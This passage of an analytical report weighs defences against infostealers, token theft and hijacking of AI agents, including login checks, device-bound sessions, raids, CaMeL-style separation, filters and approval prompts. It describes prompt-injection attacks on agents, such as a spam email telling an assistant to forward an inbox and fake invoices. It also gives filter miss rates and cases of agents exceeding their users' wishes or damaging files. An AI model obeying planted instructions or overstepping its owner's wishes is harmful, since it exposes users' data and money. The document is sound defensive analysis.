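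The record for agents is much shorter, and growth makes most of it irrelevant. Codex had under a million weekly users in February and, counted together with ChatGPT Work, over 35 million in September. An attacker who needed 20 million users to make an attack worthwhile would have had no reason to try before August, so we can't infer anything about him from the quiet months before then.

The history of other software is more informative, and it isn't reassuring. One of the studies that Nagaraj and Lee cite traces how the NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from company to company along supply chains. The attack started from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and destroyed files that victims had no real way to buy back. The program mattered to the attackers because so many Ukrainian businesses had to use it, but a thief looking for income would have had little use for it.

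## Defences against stolen logins and the markets that sell them

Sabotage of a whole platform may be rare, but thieves copy logins and tokens from ordinary computers every day. A defence has to make these thefts unprofitable, by raising the cost of each compromise or reducing what it brings in, but it doesn't have to stop every one. Criminals' success rates and the prices they charge each other help to show whether a defence is working.

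### How a price can measure a defence

The success rate is the simpler measure. A defence that cuts it from 10% to 1% makes each success ten times as expensive.

Prices need more careful interpretation, because a good defence can raise or lower them. Some criminals sell attacks as a service, such as getting into an email account that the customer names. Their price has to cover their costs, so it should rise when accounts become harder to enter. Others sell stolen data, such as logs. The price of a log rises if computers become harder to infect, because logs become scarcer, but falls if banks start to reject stolen cookies, because buyers can do less with it.

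Suppose one log in ten opens an account worth $100, so buyers pay $10 a log. If a new check at the bank cuts that share to one in a hundred, buyers will pay about $1, and an operator who spends 50 cents on each infection will keep 50 cents instead of $9.50. In this case, the price falls by 90% because the defence works. But a glut of logs would also lower the price, without protecting anybody. To tell the two apart, we need to know how often stolen logins still work.

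### What hired hijackers charge

For the 2019 study *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues in San Diego and at Google posed as customers and paid criminals to break into Gmail accounts. The accounts belonged to invented people, each with a website, a Facebook profile and a colleague or spouse. To log in, an attacker needed the password and a code that Google sent by text message. Of the 27 services the researchers contacted, only five made a real attempt, and three of those got in.

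The successful hijackers sent emails that seemed to come from Google or from someone the victim knew. The emails linked to a fake Google login page that collected the password and then the code, which the hijackers immediately entered on the real site. The researchers played the victim and entered both, so these successes don't show how often real people fall for the trick.

Here is what three of the services were asking in October 2018.

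| Account | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.ru | $77 | $77 | $62 |
| Yahoo | $384 | $231 | $92 |
| Gmail | $384 | $385 | $92 |

Service C supplied only the Gmail password. When the researchers paid extra for it to get past the code, it stopped replying. Services A and B could get past the code, so the gap between $92 and about $385 is a rough price for that ability, although three sellers are too few for a reliable estimate.

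Service A had charged $123 for a Gmail account in 2017, so its price had tripled in under two years. Another service raised its quote from $307 to $690 when it found that an account needed a code. But the most the researchers paid for a successful break-in was $460, and services B and C didn't change their prices.

Mirian and colleagues suggest that A may have raised its price for Google accounts because Google made them harder to enter, or because A lost customers and had to spread its fixed costs over fewer of them. A's price for Yahoo accounts rose in much the same way, so improvements at Google alone probably don't explain the change.

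The three services that got in all used the same automated login tool, so Google could identify 372 other accounts they had attacked over seven months. The hijackers produced a valid text message code for only 34% of these accounts, and they typically tried an account seven times before getting in or giving up. If a hijacker put $100 worth of work into each target and got into a third of them, each success would cost him about $300, not far below what A and B charged.

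Few people buy at those prices. By contrast, ready-made phishing kits, which criminals use in bulk, affected more than 12 million people a year at the time. Someone with a grudge against Ruth might pay $385 to read her email, but a thief who expects to make $10 from her won't. These prices are eight years old, though, and AI tools have probably made convincing emails easier to write since then.

### Extra login checks and passkeys

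A second check at login does much more against criminals who attack in bulk. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts that use Microsoft's login system. Specialists had reviewed a sample of suspicious logins between April and September 2022 and decided which were real break-ins. Meyer and colleagues extrapolated from this sample to estimate the number of break-ins among all accounts.

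One study estimated that attackers got into about 1% of accounts without a second login check and 0.0079% of those with one, a reduction of 99.2%. Some of the difference may arise because organisations that require a second check are probably more careful in other ways too.

A second test partly avoids this problem by looking only at accounts whose passwords had leaked. These included 7,861 accounts with an extra login check where attackers had demonstrably tried the password. The check protected 98.6% of them. It failed 1.66% of the time when the code came by text message and just under 1% when it came through Microsoft's authenticator app.

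A leaked password for a protected account works about one time in 69. If a working login sells for $7, the median price on Database Market, the leaked password is worth about 10 cents.

The hired hijackers got past text message codes far more often than this, because they put effort into each victim. Meyer and colleagues cite a Google study that found the same pattern in consumer accounts. Extra checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

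Passkeys defeat the fake login page as well. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. Ruth's device keeps the private key, and the website holds the matching public key. When she logs in, the device proves it has the private key without sending it. The proof works only for the site where she registered the passkey, so a fake page collects nothing a thief can use.

Boyton and Sancho say passkeys are lowering the price of stolen passwords, but they give no prices from before and after. They expect thieves to turn to the steps around the login, such as recovering a lost account or adding a new device. If a shop lets a customer replace a lost passkey by clicking a link in an email, anyone who takes over her email account can also get into her shop account.

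Neither defence does much against an infostealer, because a copied cookie or token lets the thief skip the login. Nurmi and colleagues made this point about the sessions on sale at Genesis Market, and found that some infected computers had well-known antivirus products installed. The Microsoft figures come from suspicious logins in 2022 and don't measure the theft of cookies or tokens.

### Locking the cookies away

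In July 2024, Google added a feature to Chrome on Windows that encrypts cookies to stop other programs, including malware, from reading them. Elastic Security Labs, the research team of a security company, says the feature made malware authors' work harder, but within months many of them had written new code to bypass it. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen logins, lists nine infostealers that got round it, including Lumma, Vidar and StealC.

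This kind of defence adds to the malware author's fixed costs, which he can spread over all his customers. Lumma's developer told an interviewer in 2023 that he had about 400 active clients, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025). His cheapest plan cost $250. If getting round Chrome's new protection cost him $20,000, that would be a one-time cost of $50 per client. The operators who rent the malware pay nothing more for each computer they infect.

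Licence prices don't seem to have risen either. More than a year after Chrome's change, Trend Micro described Vidar's price as a consistent $300. The lock may still have helped for a few months, and it may have driven out malware authors with too few customers to cover the cost of getting around it. Each new version of the lock also adds to the remaining authors' development costs.

### Tokens that expire quickly

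Another approach is to let the thief copy a token but make sure it stops working soon. How well this works depends on how fast he is. Suppose he is equally likely to get round to a token at any moment and takes a time T on average. If the token has a time L left, the chance that he uses it before it expires is

1 − e^(−L/T)

The table compares two thieves. One sells his logs on a market, so it takes three days on average before anybody tries a token. The other uses software that tries a token after ten minutes on average.

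| Time left on the token | Used in time, three-day average | Used in time, ten-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 day | 28% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 39% |

Session tokens that expire after an hour would ruin the business of a thief who sells stolen logins later, but would hardly affect one who uses them immediately. Criminals are moving towards immediate use. *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* (Muncaster, 2026) relays a report by Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, on systems that take in new logs as soon as the malware delivers them and try the stolen sessions on thousands of services at once.

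Short access token lifetimes also annoy users, who have to log in again. Many services avoid this with refresh tokens, which renew access without another login. If both tokens are stored in the same folder, a thief can take both, and the short lifetime gives little protection.

### Sessions tied to one computer

Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger of Google write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system. Their solution uses the security chip found in most modern computers. When a user logs in, the chip creates a private key that can't leave the computer. The website then gives the browser short-lived cookies and renews them only if the browser proves that it has the key. A thief can still copy a cookie, but it soon expires, and he can't renew it without the key.

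Google made this protection available to Chrome users on Windows in April 2026 and plans to add Macs. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the protection has been on by default since late May for customers of Workspace, the company's service for organisations. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft where it is in use, but they don't say how large.

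The free logs that Okta analysed in August don't yet show an effect. About 94% of the Google cookies in them had not expired. But many of the victims were probably using personal accounts, some of the infections may have been old, and an expiry date doesn't show whether Google would still have accepted the cookie.

A thief can get round device binding by staying on the victim's computer and using the victim's own browser. One of the hijackers that Mirian and colleagues hired tried something like this with a remote-control program, but it didn't work. The method is a much worse business than selling logs. The thief has to keep his malware running unnoticed, and he can act only while the computer is on. He also has to sell a live connection that may break at any time, instead of a file that he can sell to a stranger next week. Cheap AI agents could do the waiting and clicking for him, so device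 binding may lose some of its value as those agents improve.

It also doesn't protect against phishing. If Ruth types her password and code into a fake page, the thief uses them to log in on his own computer, and the website ties the new session to that computer's chip.

### What protects an agent's tokens

Browser defences protect only what the browser stores. The AI agent OpenClaw keeps its access tokens in ordinary files. If it is installed on a laptop with the latest version of Chrome, a thief may find that the owner's bank cookies have expired while the agent's tokens still work.

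Agents also make login checks harder to use. Ruth can tap a fingerprint reader when she logs in to her calendar, but her agent moves lessons while she is teaching. It needs access without her, which requires a stored token or a way to get a new one.

For a cloud agent such as Muse, a thief needs the victim's login to the agent's website. Tying that login to the victim's computer would help, but the website's owner has to add support for it. Google has done so for Workspace accounts, and the protection should extend to people who use its Gemini AI through such an account in Chrome on Windows.

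| Defence | Against phishing and leaked passwords | With malware on the computer | For an agent's stored tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra login code | Strong in bulk, weaker against a determined attacker | Little, because the thief copies the session | Little, because the tokens come after the login |
| Passkey | Strong, except through account recovery | Little, for the same reason | Little, for the same reason |
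| Locked storage | None | Until malware authors get round it | None where the agent uses ordinary files, as OpenClaw does |
| Short-lived tokens | Little | Good against slow thieves | Little if a refresh token sits beside them |
| Session tied to the computer | None | Good against copying, weak against malware that stays | Covers browser logins to sites that support it |

The most useful step for an agent that runs on its owner's computer would be to tie its tokens to the computer's security chip, as Chrome does with cookies. An agent's maker can't do this alone, because the services that issue the tokens would have to require proof of a key held in the chip.

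### The raid on Lumma

Police and companies can also disrupt criminals' supply of stolen logins. In May 2025, Microsoft, the US Department of Justice and police agencies in Europe and Japan acted against Lumma, then the leading infostealer. Microsoft had counted more than 394,000 Windows computers infected with it in two months. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 web domains that the malware depended on. Lumma's developer said it lost almost 2,500 domains, according to Check Point.

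The agencies couldn't seize the main server because of its location, so they broke into it and wiped it and its backups. They also set up a fake login page to collect details of Lumma's customers, and posted messages claiming that the people behind Lumma were already cooperating.

Two days after the operation against Lumma, a Telegram bot was offering 95 logs that the malware had collected, and by 29 May it was offering 406. Recorded Future's *Behind the Curtain* says Lumma's operators rebuilt its infrastructure within days. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that attacks were increasing again by June and July, although the operators were spreading the malware more discreetly.

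The total number of infections doesn't seem to have fallen since police raided the market leader. Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, 27% more than in the previous six months, which implies about 5.8 million in the second half of 2025. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* gives Flashpoint's total for all of 2025 as 11.1 million, which leaves about 5.3 million for the first half, most of them before the raid. If Flashpoint counted the same way throughout, infections rose in the six months after the raid. They might have risen more without it, but the growth makes a large effect unlikely.

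Lumma's customers had plenty of alternatives. The CLR Team, the gang that lends out malware for a share of the proceeds, replaced Lumma with Rhadamanthys in its control panel. Police took down Rhadamanthys in November 2025, and by January 2026 the most widely used infostealer was a new version of Vidar. For an operator who infects 2,000 computers, buying a $300 Vidar licence adds 15 cents to the cost of each infection, and only in the first campaign. In the first half of 2026 the three leading infostealers were Vidar, StealC and Lumma itself.

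The same thing had happened with RedLine, which dominated the market until police acted against it in October 2024. Boyton and Sancho say infections recovered as RedLine's customers spread out among its competitors.

### When customers stop trusting a seller

The raid may have hurt Lumma most by damaging its reputation, which Check Point thought would matter more than the lost servers. If each of the developer's 400 clients paid $250 a month, he would take in $100,000 a month. A week without service would then cost him about $23,000, while permanently losing a quarter of his clients would cost him $25,000 every month.

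In the autumn of 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro reported that the malware's activity then fell markedly and many customers moved to Vidar and StealC. Distrust seems to have slowed the recovery of Rhadamanthys too. But because Lumma's customers switched sellers, most of the damage fell on that one brand.

Police have since tried raiding the same target repeatedly. Martin (2026), in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*, reports that StealC's operators rebuilt their network after a raid in June 2026 and lost more than 100 servers in another raid in November. Carsten Meywirth, a senior German investigator, argues that anyone who rebuilds leaves new leads. Police made no arrests in November, though.

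In June, investigators also restricted access to €41 million in cryptocurrency linked to StealC and other malware. Unlike seizing servers, this takes away money criminals have already made. If an operator expects to lose a fifth of his earnings this way, his gain per compromise falls by a fifth, even if he switches to other malware such as Vidar.

### Why a log shop is easier to replace than a bank

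Nurmi and colleagues advised police to concentrate on the wholesale step, where operators sell stolen access to buyers, and called it the weakest link. In the trade they traced, there were many operators and many buyers, but Genesis Market was the only large shop connecting them. Stolen access loses value quickly, so operators who can't find a buyer in time have little left to sell.

The FBI had already seized Genesis's domain when their study came out, so the advice has been tested. By the first half of 2025, Russian Market was the leading shop. Boyton and Sancho report that the log trade also kept growing after police closed two large criminal forums, Cracked and Nulled, in 2025.

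The advice resembles the lesson of *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study of spam, which found that a few banks handled most of the payments for the goods that spammers advertised. Spammers need a bank to take card payments, and banks are hard to replace because one that accepts a spammer risks its licence and reputation. By contrast, a log shop needs software, a server and a cryptocurrency wallet. Genesis had a large share of the trade, but a competitor could build everything it had.

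A company that hosts criminals' servers may fall somewhere in between. German investigators traced the rebuilt StealC network to Virtualine, a hosting provider that the FBI seized in October. Few hosts will knowingly protect criminals, but new ones can open without permission.

The resale of stolen AI access is closer to spam in this respect. Resellers of Claude or Gemini can't switch to another supplier of the same model, so all their sales depend on a company that can cancel their stolen keys. Many substitute a cheaper model, but customers who notice will pay less. AI companies may therefore have more power over this trade than police have over the trade in logs, if they can spot the stolen keys quickly enough.

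### Where prices have moved

Extra login checks have the best evidence of a lasting effect on attackers' success rates and on the price of a hijacked account. The checks made stolen passwords less useful, but criminals switched to stealing login sessions, and the business as a whole remained profitable.

The action against Lumma mostly moved the trade elsewhere. Stolen access has not become more expensive, as it would have if raids had made it scarce. Vidar's licence cost $300 before and after the action, and logs are still cheap. Flashpoint counted 45% more ransomware victims in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and named cheap access to victims' networks as one of the causes.

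Sessions tied to one computer are too new for their effectiveness to be judged from market prices. If they work, logs with protected Google sessions should sell for less than similar logs with unprotected ones, and sellers may begin to advertise which kind they have. Malware authors would also have a reason to keep infostealers on infected computers for longer, whereas many now steal data and leave. For agents, the warning sign would be buyers paying extra for token files because the browser's cookies no longer work.

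## Limits on what an agent can do, and a ranking of defences

If the tokens in an agent's folder become the easiest logins to steal, thieves' income will depend on what those tokens allow. Ruth and the company behind her agent can limit which actions the agent may take, what it reads and how much it may spend. These limits still work after a thief has copied a token or steered the agent, when a passkey no longer helps.

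### Narrow permissions

Ruth's agent moves lessons and writes to parents, so it needs a token that can change her calendar and one that can send email, but not one that can read ten years of her mail. A thief who copied the narrower tokens could wreck her timetable and write to parents in her name, but he couldn't open the password resets that shops send her. In the formula for the cost per useful hijack, narrow permissions lower g, the share of hijacked agents that can do something valuable. When tokens are copied, narrow permissions lower v, the gain per compromise.

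Rubín wants agent makers to use short-lived tokens that cover as few actions as possible and are easy to revoke. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there, so they also have to check its actions.

But people loosen these limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding assistant had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice let the assistant do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Ruth did much the same when she gave her agent full access. A limit that keeps interrupting an agent's owner probably won't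 last.

### Keeping strangers' text away from private data

According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a damaging hijack requires an agent that can read text a stranger may have written, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside. Meta recommends giving an agent at most two of these abilities in one session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

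Its example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to forward the whole inbox. The attack fails if the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, if it works in a test account with nothing private in it, or if a person checks each message to a new recipient.

Ruth's agent has all three abilities, because it reads parents' emails, opens her files and sends messages. To follow the rule, she could have it search for sheet music in a session without access to her accounts, and have the session with access read mail only from people in her address book. Emails from a criminal who had taken over a parent's mailbox would still get past this restriction. Meta warns that the rule fails if the user approves the agent's actions without checking them.

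CaMeL, a design for AI agents, builds a similar separation into a single agent. One language model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return data to the program. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to find a new parent's email and book the lesson it mentions. The program finds the email, gets the name and time from the model that read it, and creates a calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward Ruth's invoices, the agent doesn't forward them, because the program has no step for doing so.

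An attacker can still supply false data. If Ruth tells the agent to pay the account number on an invoice, the attacker can send a fake invoice with a false number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from, and its rules can block an action that depends on an untrusted value. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an injection that changes a recipient's address.

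Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent hands tasks to others. Across 949 attacks on each model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent pasted untrusted text into its instructions to another, which took the text for its user's request. No attack succeeded when the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents. But GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so most of the gain came from older models. The researchers also warn that attackers who adapt could succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

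CaMeL made agents less useful. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the models' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, and that of the two strongest models by 13.4 points. The model that writes the program has to plan every step before it sees any of the data.

Other researchers use information-flow control, in which each piece of data is labelled by how far its source is trusted and who may see it, and software checks the labels before the agent acts. In *SPA* (2026), this cut successful attacks from a few to none but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. *APPA* (2026) reports that agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. The tests differ too much to compare these results directly.

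Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off most directly in *FLOWSH*. FLOWSH applies such labels to the commands an agent runs on a computer. They gave an agent 17 office tasks, three times each, and compared FLOWSH with sandboxes, which are fixed limits on the files and websites an agent can use. For injection, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model did once planted text reached it.

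| Limits on the agent | Tasks completed with a perfect approver | Approval requests per completed task | Tasks completed with nobody to ask | Attacks that succeeded with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0% |

With no person to ask, FLOWSH completed all 24 runs of tasks that did not combine untrusted text with private data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. Ruth most wants an agent for tasks that combine them, such as answering a parent's email after checking the calendar. The researchers wrote the tasks, so completion rates may be different for ordinary work.

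### Filters and trained resistance

AI companies also lower s, the share of agents that obey a planted instruction, by training models to ignore such instructions and adding filters that check what the agent reads or does. In Claude Code's auto mode, one filter looks for planted instructions in incoming text and warns the agent. Another checks the agent's actions. It receives the user's messages and the actions, but not the text the agent has read or its reasons for acting, so planted text can't reach it directly.

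Such filters rarely disrupt the user's work. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the action filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the agent can usually find another way after a wrong block. The filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted with no attacker involved.

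Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several models. With auto mode on, no attack worked against the three Claude models tested, but only 0.09% had worked without it, so the result is weak evidence that the filter works. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. OpenAI's own automatic reviewer cut the success rate on that model from 19% to 5.8%, so an attacker would need about three times as many attempts for each hijack.

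A filter also hurts attackers if its maker can update it quickly. Google's Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that changing fixed rules, such as which tools an agent may use in sequence, takes effect faster than retraining a model does. The attacker in the earlier example spent $400 putting an instruction on a busy page, where one visit in 1,000 gave him a useful hijack. Each useful hijack costs him $5 if 80,000 agents visit before somebody blocks the instruction, but $200 if only 2,000 do.

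### Asking the owner

The usual safeguard against risky actions is to make the agent ask for permission, but people mostly say yes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. So Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command.

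The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the auto mode filter blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the filter missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own files were not at stake, but other evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear. In *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), three people without expertise approved between 69% and 77% of the requests they saw, most of them for actions an attacker had planted.

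*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than less experienced users, but also interrupt the agent more often.

A check that catches 13.6% of hijacks raises the attacker's cost per useful hijack by 16%, while one that catches 89% raises it ninefold.

People may make better decisions about payments, since a name and an amount are easier to judge than a command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they consider a question more carefully when it is rare and important. FLOWSH helps because it rarely requests permission. In 39 of the 45 attack runs, its first request was about the attack itself.

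The approval request also has to describe the action accurately. A hostile page can label a button "Confirm delivery" when clicking it sends money. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes a confirmation, shown separately from the page, that takes its details from the action the agent is about to perform. The paper's test pages hide the recipient, inflate the amount or change the payment after approval.

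### Delays and caps on payments

A delay gives Ruth time to notice a payment she didn't want. Suppose her agent's first payment to any new shop waits for a day, and she reads the notice after eight hours on average. If she is equally likely to read it at any moment, the chance that she sees it in time is

1 − e^(−24/8) = 95%

With a delay of one hour, it falls to 12%. The delay is a small inconvenience to her if she mostly buys from the same shops, because only her first purchase from each shop has to wait. It doesn't help if she reads about a $9 subscription and mistakes it for one of her own.

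A spending cap limits v directly. In the earlier example of stolen AI keys, the average key yielded $2,450 of use, mostly because one in ten had no cap. If every key were capped at $500, resellers offering 90% off would take in $50 per key instead of $245. The cap would remove four-fifths of their income and affect only one customer in ten. But it must be set where the stolen login can't change it, because thieves with privileged accounts have removed spending limits before.

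### How quickly someone ends the theft

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask how a defender should divide money between finding weaknesses first and ending compromises quickly. They use a Stackelberg model, a game in which one side, here the defender, commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding.

Both sides then race to find the same weakness. If the attacker finds weaknesses at a rate x and the defender at a rate m, the attacker wins the race with probability x/(x + m). He then earns money until the defender ends the compromise. If the defender does so at a rate μ, this takes 1/μ on average, so the attacker's expected time in control is

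x/(x + m) × 1/μ

The attacker pays for his search in advance and chooses the x that earns him most. He gives up altogether when

m × μ ≥ b/k

where b is what he earns per unit of time and k is what it costs him to raise x by one. The defender can reach this threshold by searching harder, by responding faster or by doing some of both. AI tools that halve the attacker's costs double the threshold.

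When attacks are cheap, defenders gain more from spending on faster response than on finding weaknesses. In one example, Majumdar and Chavan cut the attacker's cost to an eighth of its usual level and compared a defender who could spend money only on finding weaknesses with one who could also pay for a faster response.

| | Can only search | Can also respond faster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker gets in | 79% | 73% |
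| Expected time in control | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Defender's spending plus losses | 6.57 | 4.10 |

The units are arbitrary. The defender who had a choice spent all his extra money on responding 2.4 times as fast. The attacker still got in nearly as often but kept control for much less time.

All the numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that the attacker earns money at a steady rate. That fits LLMjacking, where the reseller Jet Night ran up its victim's bill over several hours, and cutting off its access after one hour might have saved most of the money. The assumption is a poor fit for other thefts. For example, a thief who copies Ruth's notes about her pupils has all of them within a minute.

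The model also leaves out who notices an attack. Rubín says that changing browser passwords is no longer enough after an infostealer infection, and that the owner should also use a clean device to end her AI service's sessions, replace the keys her agent's tools use and look for unfamiliar activity. But Ruth probably won't know she is infected. The services that issued her tokens are more likely to notice someone using one from an unfamiliar computer.

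### When a defence gives attackers a reason to invest

Better defences can also lead attackers to spend more. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and also helps him get round whatever defence exists, for instance by rewriting an instruction until a filter misses it. Getting round a defence is worth nothing against a victim who has none. The chance of a break-in is

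q·h / (q·h + (1 − q)(1 + e·I))

where q is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the boost that AI gives the attack, I is the defender's investment and e is how much protection each unit of it still provides. As the attacker invests, h rises and e falls.

In this invented example, half of all attacks succeed when neither side uses AI. The attacker can pay $1,000 for a tool that raises h from 1 to 1.1 and cuts e from 1 to 0.25. A break-in is worth $10,000 to him.

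| Defender's investment (I) | Chance without the tool | Chance with it | What the tool adds for the attacker | Does he buy it? | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% | $240 | No | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 42% | $1,730 | Yes | 42% |
| 50 | 2% | 8% | $560 | No | 2% |

A small investment in defence makes the tool worth buying for the attacker, so the risk falls only to 42% instead of halving as the defender expects. A defender who invests a great deal is safe because the tool no longer helps the attacker enough to be worth buying. In Bono's model, too, the attacker's best response first rises and then falls as defence increases.

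More defence lowers the risk in every row, so the result does not justify doing nothing. Bono also thinks AI tools have become so cheap that attackers now use them whatever the defender does, so the provocation is mostly in the past. He does not fit the model to data, and he treats all the places a defender has to protect as identical.

He puts more weight on sharing what defenders learn. If a defender divides a fixed amount of attention among ten such places, each extra unit of attack counts for ten times as much relative to a unit of defence as it would with one place. If signs of an attack in one place are fully useful for detecting it in the others, that disadvantage disappears. Even if they are only a tenth as useful, the disadvantage falls from a factor of ten to about five.

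This favours defences run by the agent's maker. Ruth sees only the strange emails she receives, while the maker can see the same planted text reaching a thousand users and can block it for everyone. Bono argues less formally that companies spend too much on private defences, which partly divert attackers to other targets, and too little on sharing signals, since most of the benefit of sharing goes to others.

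### Decoys for AI attackers

An AI agent that breaks into computers spends tokens on every step, so a defender could try to waste its budget with honeypots, decoy machines that look vulnerable. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on 20 machines, eight of them decoys, with a budget of $1 to $5.

Each decoy the agent entered cost 50 cents on average if it carried on without checking, and 4.2 cents if it first checked whether the machine behaved like a real one and could send data out. There were two decoys for every three real machines, so an attacker who entered them all would pay an extra 33 cents per real machine without the check and 3 cents with it. With a $5 budget and the check, the agent broke into 3.66 real machines on average, at $1.37 each.

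A criminal who expects to make even $10 from a machine would hardly notice the extra cost of dealing with decoys. The check worked because only the real machines could make outgoing connections, so a more convincing decoy might cost him more. The agent ran on o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, and the researchers ran only three trials at each budget.

Decoys are probably more useful as alarms. A fake token in Ruth's agent folder would cost almost nothing. She would never use it, so any attempt to use it would show the service that someone had copied the folder, and the service could then cancel the real tokens.

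### The same theft against each defence

Suppose a thief buys 10,000 logs at $3 each for the agent tokens in them, and 5% of the logs hold a token worth $200 to him. He pays $30,000 and takes in $100,000, for a profit of $70,000. The table shows what happens when a defence changes one of these numbers. It also covers a thief who has already paid for the logs, perhaps because he wanted the passwords.

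| Change | Logs bought for the tokens | Logs already paid for | Already paid for, and each token takes $50 of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Logs cost $6 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Only 0.5% hold a usable token | −$20,000 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| A token is worth at most $40 | −$10,000 | $20,000 | $0, because he doesn't try |

The first column would break even if the log price rose to $10, the share of usable tokens fell to 1.5%, or a token's value fell to $60. Each is a change by a factor of about 3.3, so the choice between them depends on how far real defences can move each number. Police raids have not made logs more expensive. Extra login checks cut the success rate of stolen passwords by about 99%, and tying tokens to one computer might have a similar effect on stolen tokens. An owner or a maker can set a cap at any figure.

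Weaker defences can be effective in combination. If logs cost $4.50, 2.5% of them hold a usable token and each token is worth $100, the thief loses $20,000, but any one of these changes alone would still leave him a profit.

Once a thief has paid for the logs, every token that works is nearly pure profit. Making most tokens useless takes away 90% of his income, but he carries on with the rest. A $40 cap on what he can take with each token leaves him more money than that, as long as using a token is free. If each token takes $50 worth of work to turn into money, only the cap, of the two defences, ends the theft.

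Hijacked agents change the order again. Suppose a thief spends $2,000 on a planted instruction that reaches 100,000 agents. Suppose 1% of them obey, one in ten of those can do something valuable, and each of these 100 is worth $200 to the thief.

| Defence | Thief's profit |
|---|---|
| None | $18,000 |
| Tokens tied to the computer, or dearer logs | $18,000 |
| Owners confirm, and catch 13.6% | $15,280 |
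| Cap of $40 | $2,000 |
| Filter that stops 89% | $200 |
| Permissions so narrow that one in 100 can do something valuable | $0 |
| Strict separation in every agent | −$2,000 |

Tying tokens to the computer doesn't help here because the agent still runs on that computer with its own valid tokens. Strict separation works best, but only if everyone accepts it. If only one owner in ten does, the thief still makes $16,000. A filter that blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions is much easier to give to everyone, so it probably does more good in practice.

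The ranking below is for attacks on agents. For stolen passwords, extra login checks would come near the top.

| Rank | Defence | Copied tokens | Hijacked agents | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spending caps and narrow permissions | Strong | Strong | Owners who reach the limit, and services that have to offer narrower tokens |
| 2 | Tokens tied to one computer, or quickly revoked | Strong | None from tying, some from revoking | Services that issue tokens, and agent makers |
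| 3 | Filters and trained resistance | Little | Strong until attackers adapt | AI companies |
| 4 | Separating untrusted text from private data | None | Strongest where people accept it | Owners, who lose unattended work |
| 5 | Delay and confirmation for new recipients | Only if the bank or shop enforces it | Moderate | Owners, in time and attention |
| 6 | Extra login checks and passkeys | Little | None | Owners, in a few seconds per login |
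| 7 | Raids on malware sellers and log shops | Weak so far | None | Taxpayers |
| 8 | Decoys | Useful as alarms | Little | Whoever runs them |

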